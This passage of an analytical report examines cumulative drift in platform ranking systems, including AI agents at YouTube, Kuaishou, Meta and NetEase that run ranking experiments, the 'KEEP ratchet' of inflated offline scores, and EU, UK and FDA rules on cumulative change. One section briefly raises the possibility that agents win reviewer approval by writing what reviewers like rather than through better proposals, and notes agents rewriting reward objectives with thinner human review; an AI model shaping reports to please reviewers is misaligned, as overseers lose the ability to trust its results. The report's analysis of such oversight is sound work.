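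The strength of this argument depends on what the company could have known. It is strong when the company could have found the loss in its own archive, and weaker when the loss results from creators' reactions, which ordinary tests can't capture. If the rule is older than the managers who now apply it, it is easier to hold the company responsible than any one of them. Ignorance is no longer an excuse once a holdout or a staff report reveals the problem.

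A company can accept responsibility without knowing which change did the damage. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own job, although it had only an early assessment of how each change had contributed. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued for a legal version of this idea, in which makers of defective consumer software would be strictly liable. They would pay for the harm even if no one could show that a particular person was at fault.

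Strict liability would still require proof that the product caused the harm. In *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Eckles (2021) argued that the effects of ranking are hard to measure even with a company's internal data, because users and publishers change their behaviour in response. He added that simple definitions of what an algorithm "amplifies" ignore those reactions, so they may be a poor basis for moral or legal responsibility. Eckles disclosed that he had worked at Facebook and was a consultant to Twitter. His point about measurement is sound, but it also weakens a company's claim to know that its ranking is harmless.

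American courts have faced this problem in lawsuits over young people's use of social media. In November 2023, in the federal litigation against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the alleged design defects one by one instead of treating each platform's design as a single defect. Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for publishing what users post, blocked the product-defect claims about algorithms that promote addictive use. Claims about parental controls, age checks and the companies' alleged failure to warn users could proceed. A failure to warn can concern the product as a whole, so plaintiffs don't have to trace the harm to one launch.

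In these cases, plaintiffs use internal experiments largely to show what a company knew. A court filing that became public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had stopped, so their expectations could have exaggerated the benefit. The study could also have missed part of the benefit, since a week away may not undo the effects of years of use. Because the study compared using Facebook with not using it, the results are evidence about the whole product and not about any particular launch.

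This use of experiments gives companies a reason to avoid holdouts. Records of individual tests mostly show small, acceptable effects, but a holdout might document a large cumulative harm that a plaintiff could put before a jury, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running one. Eckles warned the senators that policies and rhetoric that discourage experiments could leave the public less informed and make it harder for platforms to make good decisions.

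## AI agents that run ranking experiments

In 2026, several companies reported that AI agents do much of the work before a launch review. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans a task, writes code, runs it and uses the results to choose its next step. It can read a ranking model's code, propose a change, train the changed model and compare it with the current one, and it can run many of these experiments in parallel. People still review the results before a launch, but they see less of the work that produced them.

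### From an idea to a live test

Most of the agents' experiments never reach users. In an offline evaluation, an agent trains a changed model on past data and checks its predictions on data the model hasn't seen. This takes hours and uses no traffic, so only promising changes need a live A/B test.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube divides the work between two agents that share a journal of past configurations and results. The offline agent proposes changes, writes the code and scores the trained models. Once a day, the online agent ranks all the candidates, gives live traffic to the best ones, collects their results and ends tests that have dropped in its ranking. Engineers supply the first research idea and review the final metrics.

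The offline agent works in three roles. In two of them, it looks for better training methods and model structures and judges success by prediction error. In the third, it rewrites the reward, which is the quantity the ranking model learns to maximize. The reward works much like the weights in a value function. The agent can't use prediction error to compare rewards, because some are easier to predict than others, so it uses substitutes, such as how well the model's scores match long watches. One of its rewards multiplies the old formula by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In a live test, this reward raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for the part of the site under test by 0.17%.

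An agent changed what the system optimizes, and people judged the change by its metrics. This was a single change, and engineers can read the new formula in a line or two, so it isn't aggregate drift, but a long series of such changes could become drift.

On average, the agents' changes beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. The comparison may favor the agents, because some manual launches could have had other aims, such as quality or cost. The two metrics don't always move together. One change to the model's structure raised the local metric by 0.12%, but its estimated effect on the YouTube-wide metric was −0.02%, not significantly different from zero.

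Agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, handle ranking experiments from the initial idea to the verdict on the A/B test. *AgentX* (2026) reports a three-week deployment in which three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed automatic checks and human review, 100 reached live tests, and 10 did well enough for a full launch. A severe loss on a guardrail metric blocks a launch, but a moderate loss sends the decision to a person, who can still approve the launch if the gain is large enough.

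Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent for ads in March 2026. The agent drafts a plan, estimates the computing required and waits for an engineer's approval, then runs training jobs for days or weeks. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the company, describes a system that pauses for human review after each stage.

NetEase, a Chinese internet company, uses agents to improve recommendations in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Several specialized agents propose and criticize ideas, while ordinary software runs the evaluations and applies the rules for accepting a change (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026, *AutoLR*). The agents stop after packaging a candidate, and engineers choose which candidates to test on users.

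| | YouTube | Kuaishou | Meta (ads) | NetEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step agents take | Live A/B test | Verdict on the A/B test | Launch proposal | Packaged candidate |
| Decisions people keep | First idea, review of final metrics | Which ideas to code, exceptions, launch review | Plan, computing budget, review after each stage, final approval | Offline goals and limits, A/B tests, launch review |
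| Amount of work | About 100 experiments a week | 374 ideas in three weeks | Eight models for three engineers | 1,586 offline evaluations in several months |
| Reported outcome | Nine changes with live results | 10 launchable changes | Five proposals where there had been one | Nine launch reviews with gains |

These outcomes are hard to compare. For both ads systems, Meta reports model accuracy and productivity, not effects on users. NetEase sums the gains from its nine reviews to get a 10.83% rise in time spent on content, but warns that this sum is not an estimate of the overall effect. The sum is probably too high because of the winner's curse.

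### The KEEP ratchet

AutoLR gives each offline result one of three outcomes:

- DISCARD, if a protected metric falls by more than its tolerance or the gain in the main score is too small
- PACK, if the gain is moderate, in which case the system stores the change without adopting it
- KEEP, if the gain reaches a higher threshold, in which case the change becomes part of the working version against which the system tests later ideas

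KEEP creates a moving baseline inside the offline search, before any user sees a change. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a change can reach the KEEP threshold by luck. Its score then becomes the reference for later trials, and the next lucky result raises it again. The record climbs steadily even if nobody could reproduce the gains. Zhang and colleagues at NetEase call this the KEEP ratchet. They point out that a mistaken KEEP does more damage than a failed trial because it affects every later comparison.

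The evidence comes from an audit of AutoLR's logs. AutoLR could raise its threshold to allow for measured noise, but this option was off in the audited configuration, and the system had no suitable noise measurements. A single run could therefore change the baseline. The reported KEEP rates, 3.8% in one feed and 5.0% in the other, work out to about 70 of the 1,586 evaluations.

The audit applied a common minimum gain of 0.001 to the old results to test how demanding that threshold was. The middle half of all results spanned about 0.0012, so a gain just large enough to pass was no bigger than the ordinary differences between candidates. Some of those differences were real, but the logs can't show how many because nobody had repeated the evaluations under the same conditions. The audit therefore shows that the ratchet could operate at NetEase, but it doesn't establish that it did or give a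 rate of false promotions.

The proposed remedies are also untested. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a KEEP should require a gain large enough to matter, no breach of a protected metric, and a repeat evaluation under the same conditions. They also recommend that a system without suitable noise measurements hold the change instead of falling back on a fixed threshold. PACK could store promising changes in the meantime. Since people at NetEase still control A/B tests and launches, they see the immediate danger as a worse search and wasted computing time, not a bad launch.

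### A rising score without progress

Suppose the working version has a true score of 0.7000, and none of the agents' changes affects it. Each training run measures the score with a typical error of 0.0010. The system keeps a change whenever its score beats the stored one, and then stores the new score, so the stored score is always the highest so far. The table gives averages, counting the original version's measurement as the first run.

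| Runs | Changes kept | Recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.7015 | 0.7000 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.7025 | 0.7000 |
| 1,000 | 6 or 7 | 0.7032 | 0.7000 |

Requiring a minimum gain of 0.0010 reduces the number of false KEEPs, but the record still rises. After 100 runs, the system would typically have kept one or two changes and recorded a score of about 0.7022. The inflated record also makes the system more likely to reject real improvements. A change that truly adds 0.0010 would have to score 0.7032, which it would do in about one run in 70, compared with half the time if the reference were accurate.

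The system could instead retrain the current version for every comparison, so that it doesn't keep reusing a score that was high by chance. But both scores would then contain chance error, and 24 of 100 useless changes would pass, with an average apparent gain of 0.0018. Adding up those gains would give a reported improvement of 0.044. Even a change that lowers the true score by 0.0005 would pass 14% of the time, so the true score could fall although every accepted change was logged as a gain.

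A simple precaution is to record the gain from a new pair of runs that was not used to make the decision. In this example, those gains would average zero.

### How much re-testing helps

Agents in other fields have the same problem. *AutoScientists* (2026), which calls it "champion pollution", accepts a gain immediately if it is more than twice the noise, and accepts a smaller gain only if a second run also beats the current version. If the stored score is accurate, this rule reduces false promotions only from 50% to 26% of useless changes, because a useless change still has a 2% chance of passing immediately and a 24% chance of passing after a second run.

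*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a stricter rule for aerospace control problems. It reruns the top few candidates from new random starting points, and their average must beat a fixed baseline, measured many times, by at least twice the noise of a single run.

A stricter rule for promoting changes can reduce false promotions without slowing progress. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares eight promotion rules for self-improving agents that reuse the same benchmark. In three of its 30 runs, choosing the best-scoring candidate led to 35 promotions, 6 of them false, while the paper's own rule led to 10, none false. Averaged over all 30 runs, both rules improved the system by about 7 percentage points. A much stricter statistical correction gained only 2.35 points because it rejected so many real improvements.

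At Meta, Gao and colleagues found that their agents sometimes promoted a change after a single run, and that automatic reruns made this considerably less common. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a third Meta system that took such precautions on a larger scale. Over 31 days, its agents tried 1,097 changes to a model that ranks suggested searches, and accepted 325. In each round, the system ran a "variance probe" to gauge training noise, and a change had to beat the probe by 0.0005 on a weighted measure of prediction error.

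The researchers based this threshold on the average difference between earlier probe runs. If the threshold equals that average and the noise is roughly normal, a change with no effect passes about 21% of the time. If all 325 gains had been real and additive, they would have improved the measure by at least 0.16, but the final model improved it by only 0.022. The system tried about seven changes at once and did not keep every successful one, which can explain part of the gap. However, some of the changes it kept made the measure worse, and the agents removed one harmful change only after 18 further experiments.

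Li and colleagues treat the offline acceptances as decisions about where to search, and rely on an A/B test of the final model. In that test, the model raised the number of searches by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). Such a test is a good safeguard against the ratchet because it compares all the accumulated changes with the model in use. OpenAI's test of the combined GPT-4o update also evaluated the changes together, but it couldn't detect a problem that nobody was measuring.

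### Drift that re-tests would miss

The A/B test of Meta's search model also showed that results took longer to appear. The agents' objective covered only the quality of predictions, so repeating the offline evaluations would not have revealed the slowdown. The company found it because the A/B test had a guardrail metric for speed.

The KEEP ratchet produces a false record of progress on something the company measures, whereas drift in an unmeasured outcome is a real change that the record leaves out. Better statistics can prevent the false record but make the drift worse. In the running example, effects on time spent and content quality have a correlation of −0.4. If the company could measure time spent perfectly and launched every change that raised it, it would launch 1,200 of its 2,400 changes, and the losses in quality would add up to about 19%, compared with 5.2% under the original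 rule.

The two problems can also occur together. A change that passes by luck may not improve the main score but still alter which posts people see.

### What more experiments change

YouTube's agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers do the work by hand. More experiments don't lead to proportionally more launches, but each copy of Kuaishou's system produced 1.1 launchable changes a week, compared with 0.08 for an engineer.

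The agents' changes were also smaller. The eight changes for Kuaishou's main feed added 0.561% to time spent in the app, an average of 0.07% each, whereas the figures for engineers imply about 0.2% per launch. Agents would therefore need about three times as many launches to produce the same total gain. If side effects shrink along with gains, each one is harder to detect, so guardrails would catch fewer of them.

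More tests also produce more false positives. Two or three of the 100 live tests would have looked like significant improvements even if none of the changes had any effect.

Live traffic limits how many experiments agents can run. Of the 268 ideas that Kuaishou's system rejected before coding, 64.7% needed an unavailable setting, for example because a holdout or another test was using it. *AgentX* suggests checking for such conflicts before the agents generate ideas, which would leave the holdouts in place. A company in a hurry might instead end its holdouts early, and would then lose its measurement of the total effect.

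**Variety.** Agents tend to propose similar changes unless pushed to do otherwise. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on three language models 12 hours per run to improve six recommendation models. Of 4,425 experiments, 91.7% tuned settings, combined models or adjusted the training procedure, and only 1.0% changed the objective. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that agents seldom redefine the goal when free to try anything. But YouTube deliberately assigns one agent role to rewriting rewards. Li and colleagues' agents also found model structures that the team had never tried.

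Similar proposals may have similar side effects, which don't cancel out. In the earlier example, 200 launches with unrelated side effects of about 0.05% each would typically move quality up or down by 0.7%. If the side effects of any two launches had a correlation of 0.1, the typical movement would be 3.2%. Agents that learn from a shared journal of past winners could plausibly produce such a correlation, though none of these companies has reported measuring it.

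Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at zero hours, so engineers no longer learn about the system by building each change. In the Meta search campaign, they reviewed the final stack of changes for coherence. This review lets someone look at the changes as a whole, but it is difficult to predict how so many will behave together.

Gao and colleagues report that reviewers approved the agents' proposals at a much higher rate than the baseline, and they credit the agents' clearer statistics and better notes on failed attempts. This is encouraging if the proposals were better, but the agents may also just be good at writing what reviewers like to read.

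Kuaishou's system is more demanding for offline experiments with new models, requiring the agent to state before a run how the change should work and which measurements would confirm it. In one case, a new component raised a measure of prediction accuracy by 0.0003, but the measurements showed it was barely active, so the system didn't record the gain as a success. A one-line fix made the component work, and the gain rose to 0.0022.

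Delayed effects take just as long to appear when AI agents run the experiments. If effects on daily users again take a month to reach half their final size, a change launched on the first day of Kuaishou's three-week deployment would have shown only 38% of its effect by the last day. At the reported pace, the system would produce about 14 more launchable changes before half the effect appeared. It would also store the early result as a success and use it to generate new ideas, so other launches could cause the same delayed loss before anyone noticed it.

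Daily decisions can also end tests of changes that need time to work. YouTube's online agent can end a test on any day that the change falls too low in the agent's ranking. It might well have ended YouTube's earlier test of demoting tabloid-style videos before watch time recovered.

### Whether agents could reduce drift

Agents could also make drift easier to find. Tracing a loss to particular launches requires old versions that still run. Meta's search system saves every accepted change as a separate step, with the reason for it, the training job and the measurements, so engineers can rebuild the model one change at a time. Kuaishou's model-research system adds each completed run to a permanent log and requires at least two independent runs before it uses a lesson in later work.

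With records like these, agents could regularly re-test old launches, even those nobody suspects. They could also use past tests to estimate how effects on engagement and quality are correlated. Engineers may never get round to this work because much of it is tedious. Offline re-tests seem feasible, since about one in eight completed runs in Meta's search campaign (155 of 1,252) were variance probes. Re-tests on users would be harder to fit in because they compete for traffic with tests of new ideas.

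Experiments run by agents can still be poorly recorded. At NetEase, Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct the 1,586 evaluations from 4,250 log entries. They could recover the threshold in use for only 480 evaluations, all from one of the two feeds. The archive also doesn't fully link offline candidates to the packages that went to A/B tests, so the company can't reliably trace a launch back to the KEEP decisions behind it.

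So far, companies have shown that agents can keep detailed records, repeat offline runs and sometimes undo a bad change, but not that this reduces drift. Li and colleagues call for mandatory live or holdout tests of the improvements agents claim. None of these companies appears to have published a holdout result for a long series of agent-made launches, or an estimate of how such a series affected content quality.

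## Ways to limit cumulative change

A company that wants to limit aggregate drift needs a check that covers many launches together. The available checks address different causes of drift, and few companies have reported trying them.

### Comparing with a fixed earlier version

The most direct way to deal with a moving baseline is to compare each new version with a fixed earlier one as well as with the latest. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated policies for approving updates to diagnostic software. The policies differed mainly in which earlier versions an update was compared with. The software was scored on the share of ill people it detected and the share of healthy people it cleared. An update passed if tests showed that it improved at least one score and lowered neither by more than 5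 points.

In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing updates that lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the final share of healthy people cleared, and the other score ended within half a point of that share.

| Each update compared with | Gradual decline | Decline and improvement |
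|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| First version only | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| All earlier approved versions | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% |

In one simulation, comparing each update only with the latest version let through about nine of the harmful updates, which lowered both scores by seven points. Comparing only with the first version prevented this but did badly in the other simulation, because once the software had become much better than the first version, it could lose most of the improvement and still pass. Comparing with all earlier versions worked well in both simulations.

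The strict policy did worse than a looser one when every proposal was a real improvement of 4 points. Averaged over the whole run, the software cleared 75.3% of healthy people under the strict policy, compared with 77.0% when updates only had to match the latest version. When conditions kept changing which version was better, the strict policy averaged 68.7%, which is worse than the 71.1% from never updating. This matters for platforms because their topics and users change all the time.

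A ranking team would also need a separate tolerance for the total. In the earlier example of three Spotify teams, each launch had a tolerance of 1%. If the company applied the same 1% to the total since January, it would block the second launch, because one metric would have lost 0.4% twice and the pessimistic estimate of the total loss would be 0.8% + 0.49% = 1.29%. This would stop the drift along with most other work. A tolerance for a whole year has to be larger, or the company has to measure the total more precisely than it measures a single launch.

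### A yearly budget for losses

A tolerance for the total change is a budget that all launches share. Suppose a platform decides that a year's launches may together reduce content quality, its guardrail metric, by at most 1%. With 200 launches, the average allowance is 0.005% per launch. The standard error of one test in the running example is 0.05%, ten times the allowance, so reviewers couldn't tell whether a launch had stayed within it. To detect a 0.005% loss four times out of five, a test would need about 4.4 billion users in each group.

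Adding up the 200 estimates doesn't help much, because the sum has a standard error of 0.7%. A true loss of 1% could appear as anything from a 2.4% loss to a 0.4% gain.

The platform therefore has to check the total loss against the budget. With the holdout of a million users from the earlier example, the standard error is 0.084%, so a 1% loss is 12 standard errors from zero. To be reasonably sure it had stayed within the budget, the platform would want a measured loss below about 0.86%.

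The average launch in the running example lowers quality by 0.026%, five times the allowance, so the budget would run out after 38 launches, in the second week of March. After that, any launch that lowered quality would have to wait until other launches had raised it. This would give teams a reason to look for launches that raise quality, a reason they lack when the only rule is to avoid a significant loss.

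Dividing the budget among teams makes it harder to check. Five teams with 40 launches each would each get 0.2%, but the standard error of one team's summed test results is 0.32%. A separate million-user holdout for each team would reduce the standard error to 0.084%, which is just about adequate. With 20 teams, each would get 0.05%, and even separate holdouts would be too noisy. A company could still give teams shares for planning, but it would have to enforce the limit on the total or on a few large groups.

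No platform appears to have published a loss budget of this kind. The closest tested equivalent is the strict policy in Feng and colleagues' simulations, which allows 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. Each test uses part of this allowance until the test drops out of the window. If the policy spreads the allowance evenly, each test has about a 1.3% chance of wrongly approving a change, instead of the usual 5%. This limits how many bad changes get through but not their combined size. Feng and colleagues also found that no such policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic rule handle the updates in between.

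### Stricter thresholds and pooled estimates

Raising the threshold for the launch metric reduces the number of useless changes that pass by luck, but it limits side effects mainly by slowing all change. If the company in the running example required a significance level of 0.1% instead of 5%, only 24 of its 2,400 tests would lead to launches. Quality would fall by 0.9% instead of 5.2%, but the gain in time spent would shrink from 13% to 2.3%. Quality would still fall by 0.4% for each 1% gained in time spent.

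Researchers disagree on whether launch thresholds should be stricter. Chou and colleagues cite work showing that a company whose changes occasionally have very large effects should launch on much weaker evidence, and other work favouring a stricter threshold where false discoveries do a lot of harm. They recommend that companies choose a rule by testing different ones on their own past experiments.

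A better use of past experiments is to pool them to find out how much weight quality needs. Suppose the company scores each change by its estimated effect on time spent (A) plus k times its estimated effect on quality (B). If chance errors in the two estimates are independent, selecting on this score leaves quality unchanged on average when the score is uncorrelated with the true effect on quality:

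ρ × σ_A × σ_B + k × σ_B² = 0, so k = −ρ × σ_A / σ_B = 0.4

| Launch rule | Launches | Change in A | Expected change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 199 | +13.0% | −5.2% |
| A only, 0.1% significance level | 24 | +2.3% | −0.9% |
| A + 0.4 × B | 199 | +10.9% | 0 |
| A + 0.4 × B, with B from a survey of 1 in 100 users | 199 | +3.7% | 0 |

The combined score prevents the expected loss in quality and gives up only about a sixth of the gain in time spent. If only a survey can measure quality, the score is so noisy that the company gives up nearly three quarters of the gain. The company also has to update the weight when the correlation changes. If the correlation went from −0.4 to −0.6 and the company kept the old weight, quality would fall by about 2.5% over the year.

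### Removing old launches

Some launches stop being useful because their novelty wears off or later launches change their effect. A company can use reverse experiments to find these launches and remove them. Re-testing all 200 launches once would add only about 8% to the 2,400 tests in the example.

Deciding what to remove is difficult. In the running example, about 96% of launches truly raise time spent, but only about 30% would show a significant gain in a second test of the same size. If a company removed every launch that failed its re-test, most of the changes it removed would be good ones. It would do better to combine the two results. With the spreads and standard errors in the example, the expected true effect is the sum of the two estimates divided by three. A launch that gained 0.130% in its first test and lost 0.020% in the second still has an expected effect of about +0.037%.

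Removing a ranking change that has a small positive effect can still be worthwhile, because every old change makes the system harder to understand and can interact with new ones. But there seem to be no published results from a platform that removes ranking changes on a schedule, and creators may keep posting the kind of content a change encouraged after it is removed.

### Measuring outcomes outside the launch metrics

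All of these remedies depend on somebody measuring the outcome that declines. A company is less likely to miss a decline if it regularly asks users questions that play no part in launch decisions, such as whether their time on the app was well spent. Teams also have less reason to optimize for the answers if launches don't depend on them.

Suppose 60% of users answer yes to a survey question. To detect a one-point fall four times out of five, the company would need about 19,000 answers from the holdout and many more from everyone else. If 1% of people respond, it would have to ask about 1.9 million holdout users. Detecting the effect of a single launch that caused 1/200 of the fall would take 40,000 times as many answers. The wording has to stay the same from year to year, and the company needs the holdout because answers also change with the news and the season.

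*Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content*, from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, summarizes a report that compares user surveys, A/B tests and other methods by insight, cost and ethical risk. The report recommends regular evaluations over one-off exercises. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues likewise thought that at least a few long experiments were often worth the engineering work and delayed improvements. But their paper doesn't cover methods for measuring many changes together, so platforms still have little shared guidance on the problem.

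### What the law counts as a significant change

Regulators face the same choice as companies, because they can't review every small change and have to say which ones matter.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year. They must also do so before introducing functions that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A hundred separate 1% changes to ranking weights would hardly trigger this second requirement, because no single change would be critical. The yearly assessment has to consider the current design of the recommender system, so it could reveal the cumulative effect of small changes. The Act also requires a yearly independent audit, but it doesn't require a comparison with the previous year's system. Platforms must keep the documents behind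 each assessment for three years, so an auditor would have some material for that comparison.

**United Kingdom.** The Online Safety Act requires a new risk assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation. According to Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), this means a change that is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users from illegal content. Very minor or routine changes are exempt. The examples of significant changes include:

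- replacing the recommender system or adding a second one
- adding a new machine learning model that improves its predictions, for instance of clicks
- changing its overall goal, such as from views to viewing time
- any change that the company's own tests suggest may have a significant impact on the risk of illegal harm

Ofcom adds that even a relatively minor change is likely to have a significant impact on a large service. Taken literally, this would cover many ordinary launches, since large platforms replace prediction models all the time. If companies read the exemption for routine changes more broadly, a long series of small launches can stay below the threshold. The guidance covers the effect of each proposed change but includes no method for counting earlier changes.

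A draft consolidated version of Ofcom's code of practice has a separate measure for "iterative and incremental" adjustments to recommender systems. It applies to services with a medium or high risk of at least two listed harms, such as terrorism or hate. Under the draft, services that test an adjustment on users should count the posts they identify as illegal after complaints, and record how many times those posts were shown and to how many people. They should keep a log of every test and compare each result with the "existing variant", a baseline that changes whenever an adjustment is adopted.

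Suppose users in each group see illegal posts 1,000 times during a test. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of at least 4.5%. If 100 launches each raised such views by 0.5%, hardly any test would show the increase, but together the launches would raise views by about 65%. Adding up the 100 results in the log wouldn't reliably show this increase either, because the total would be about 50% with a standard error of 45%.

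A yearly review could catch the increase, depending on the evidence services use. *Risk Assessments*, an article by the law firm Wiggin, quotes a reminder from Ofcom that services must review their assessments at least once a year. Ofcom lists product tests among the additional evidence that services should consider when basic evidence isn't enough. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* criticizes the final version of an earlier code for not requiring the largest and riskiest companies to include their test results. The Integrity Institute has argued that oversight should extend to the metrics a company uses to judge success, how it tests its systems and how it weighs safety against growth.

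Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By December 2025 it had opened investigations into 92 services and issued three fines under the Act, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). The Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) quotes Ofcom as having "outstanding concerns" about several providers' risk assessments, and complains that the regulator had taken no enforcement action over them. The foundation campaigns for tougher regulation, but its complaint suggests that a weak assessment carried little immediate risk for a company. No published UK case appears to concern an accumulation of small ranking changes.

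The clearest rule about cumulative change covers medical devices in the United States. Many devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, and again after any change that could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each modified device with the most recently cleared version, even if they have made several minor changes since. If those changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance. The application should also describe earlier changes that didn't need clearance on their own, if they concern matters that a first application would have covered.

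| Rule | What leads to a new review | Version used for comparison | Can small changes stay below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A function with a likely critical impact, or a year passing | None specified | Yes, until the yearly assessment |
| UK Online Safety Act and Ofcom's guidance | A significant change, or a year passing | In the draft code's tests, the existing one | Probably, until the yearly review |
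| FDA software guidance | A cumulative effect that could be significant | The last cleared one | Not if the manufacturer follows the guidance |

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers decide for themselves whether they have reached the threshold. Each clearance also sets a new reference, so a device can change a great deal over several clearances, although someone outside the company reviews it each time.

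Under the guidance, a manufacturer that only restores a device to its last cleared specifications probably needs no new clearance, though it should still check the effects. Undoing changes could be harder for a platform in the UK. If it launched 200 small changes without a new risk assessment and then reversed them all at once, the reversal might well count as a significant change.

### Whether such checks slow improvement

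One objection to these checks is that they delay useful changes to protect a baseline that nobody chose for its merits. The company uses January's system as the baseline only because it started counting then, and that system may have been worse than those before and after it. The delays can also be unpopular. The FDA's proposed 2011 guidance on device changes caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review.

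The objection applies most strongly to checks on every launch. Google Search launched 13 changes a day in 2023, and a formal risk assessment for each would be impractical. A quarterly comparison of the whole system would cause very little delay, and engineers could keep launching as they do now unless it showed a large loss.

The baseline can also be useful without being good. If the comparison shows a large total change, the company can examine it, decide that it prefers the new version and make that the next reference. The change is then no longer drift, because somebody has decided on it. If managers approve each new reference without examining the change, the baseline still moves, only more slowly. Keeping one older version for comparison would guard against this, although its predictions would gradually go out of date.

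Losing some of the gain in time spent is a more serious objection when the outcome being protected is hard to measure. In the running example, protecting quality reduced a 13% gain by 2 points when the company could measure quality well, and by 9 points when it had only a survey. A company that cares mainly about time spent will find a 9-point loss too large. How much users lose depends on how much the extra time was worth to them, which time spent doesn't measure.
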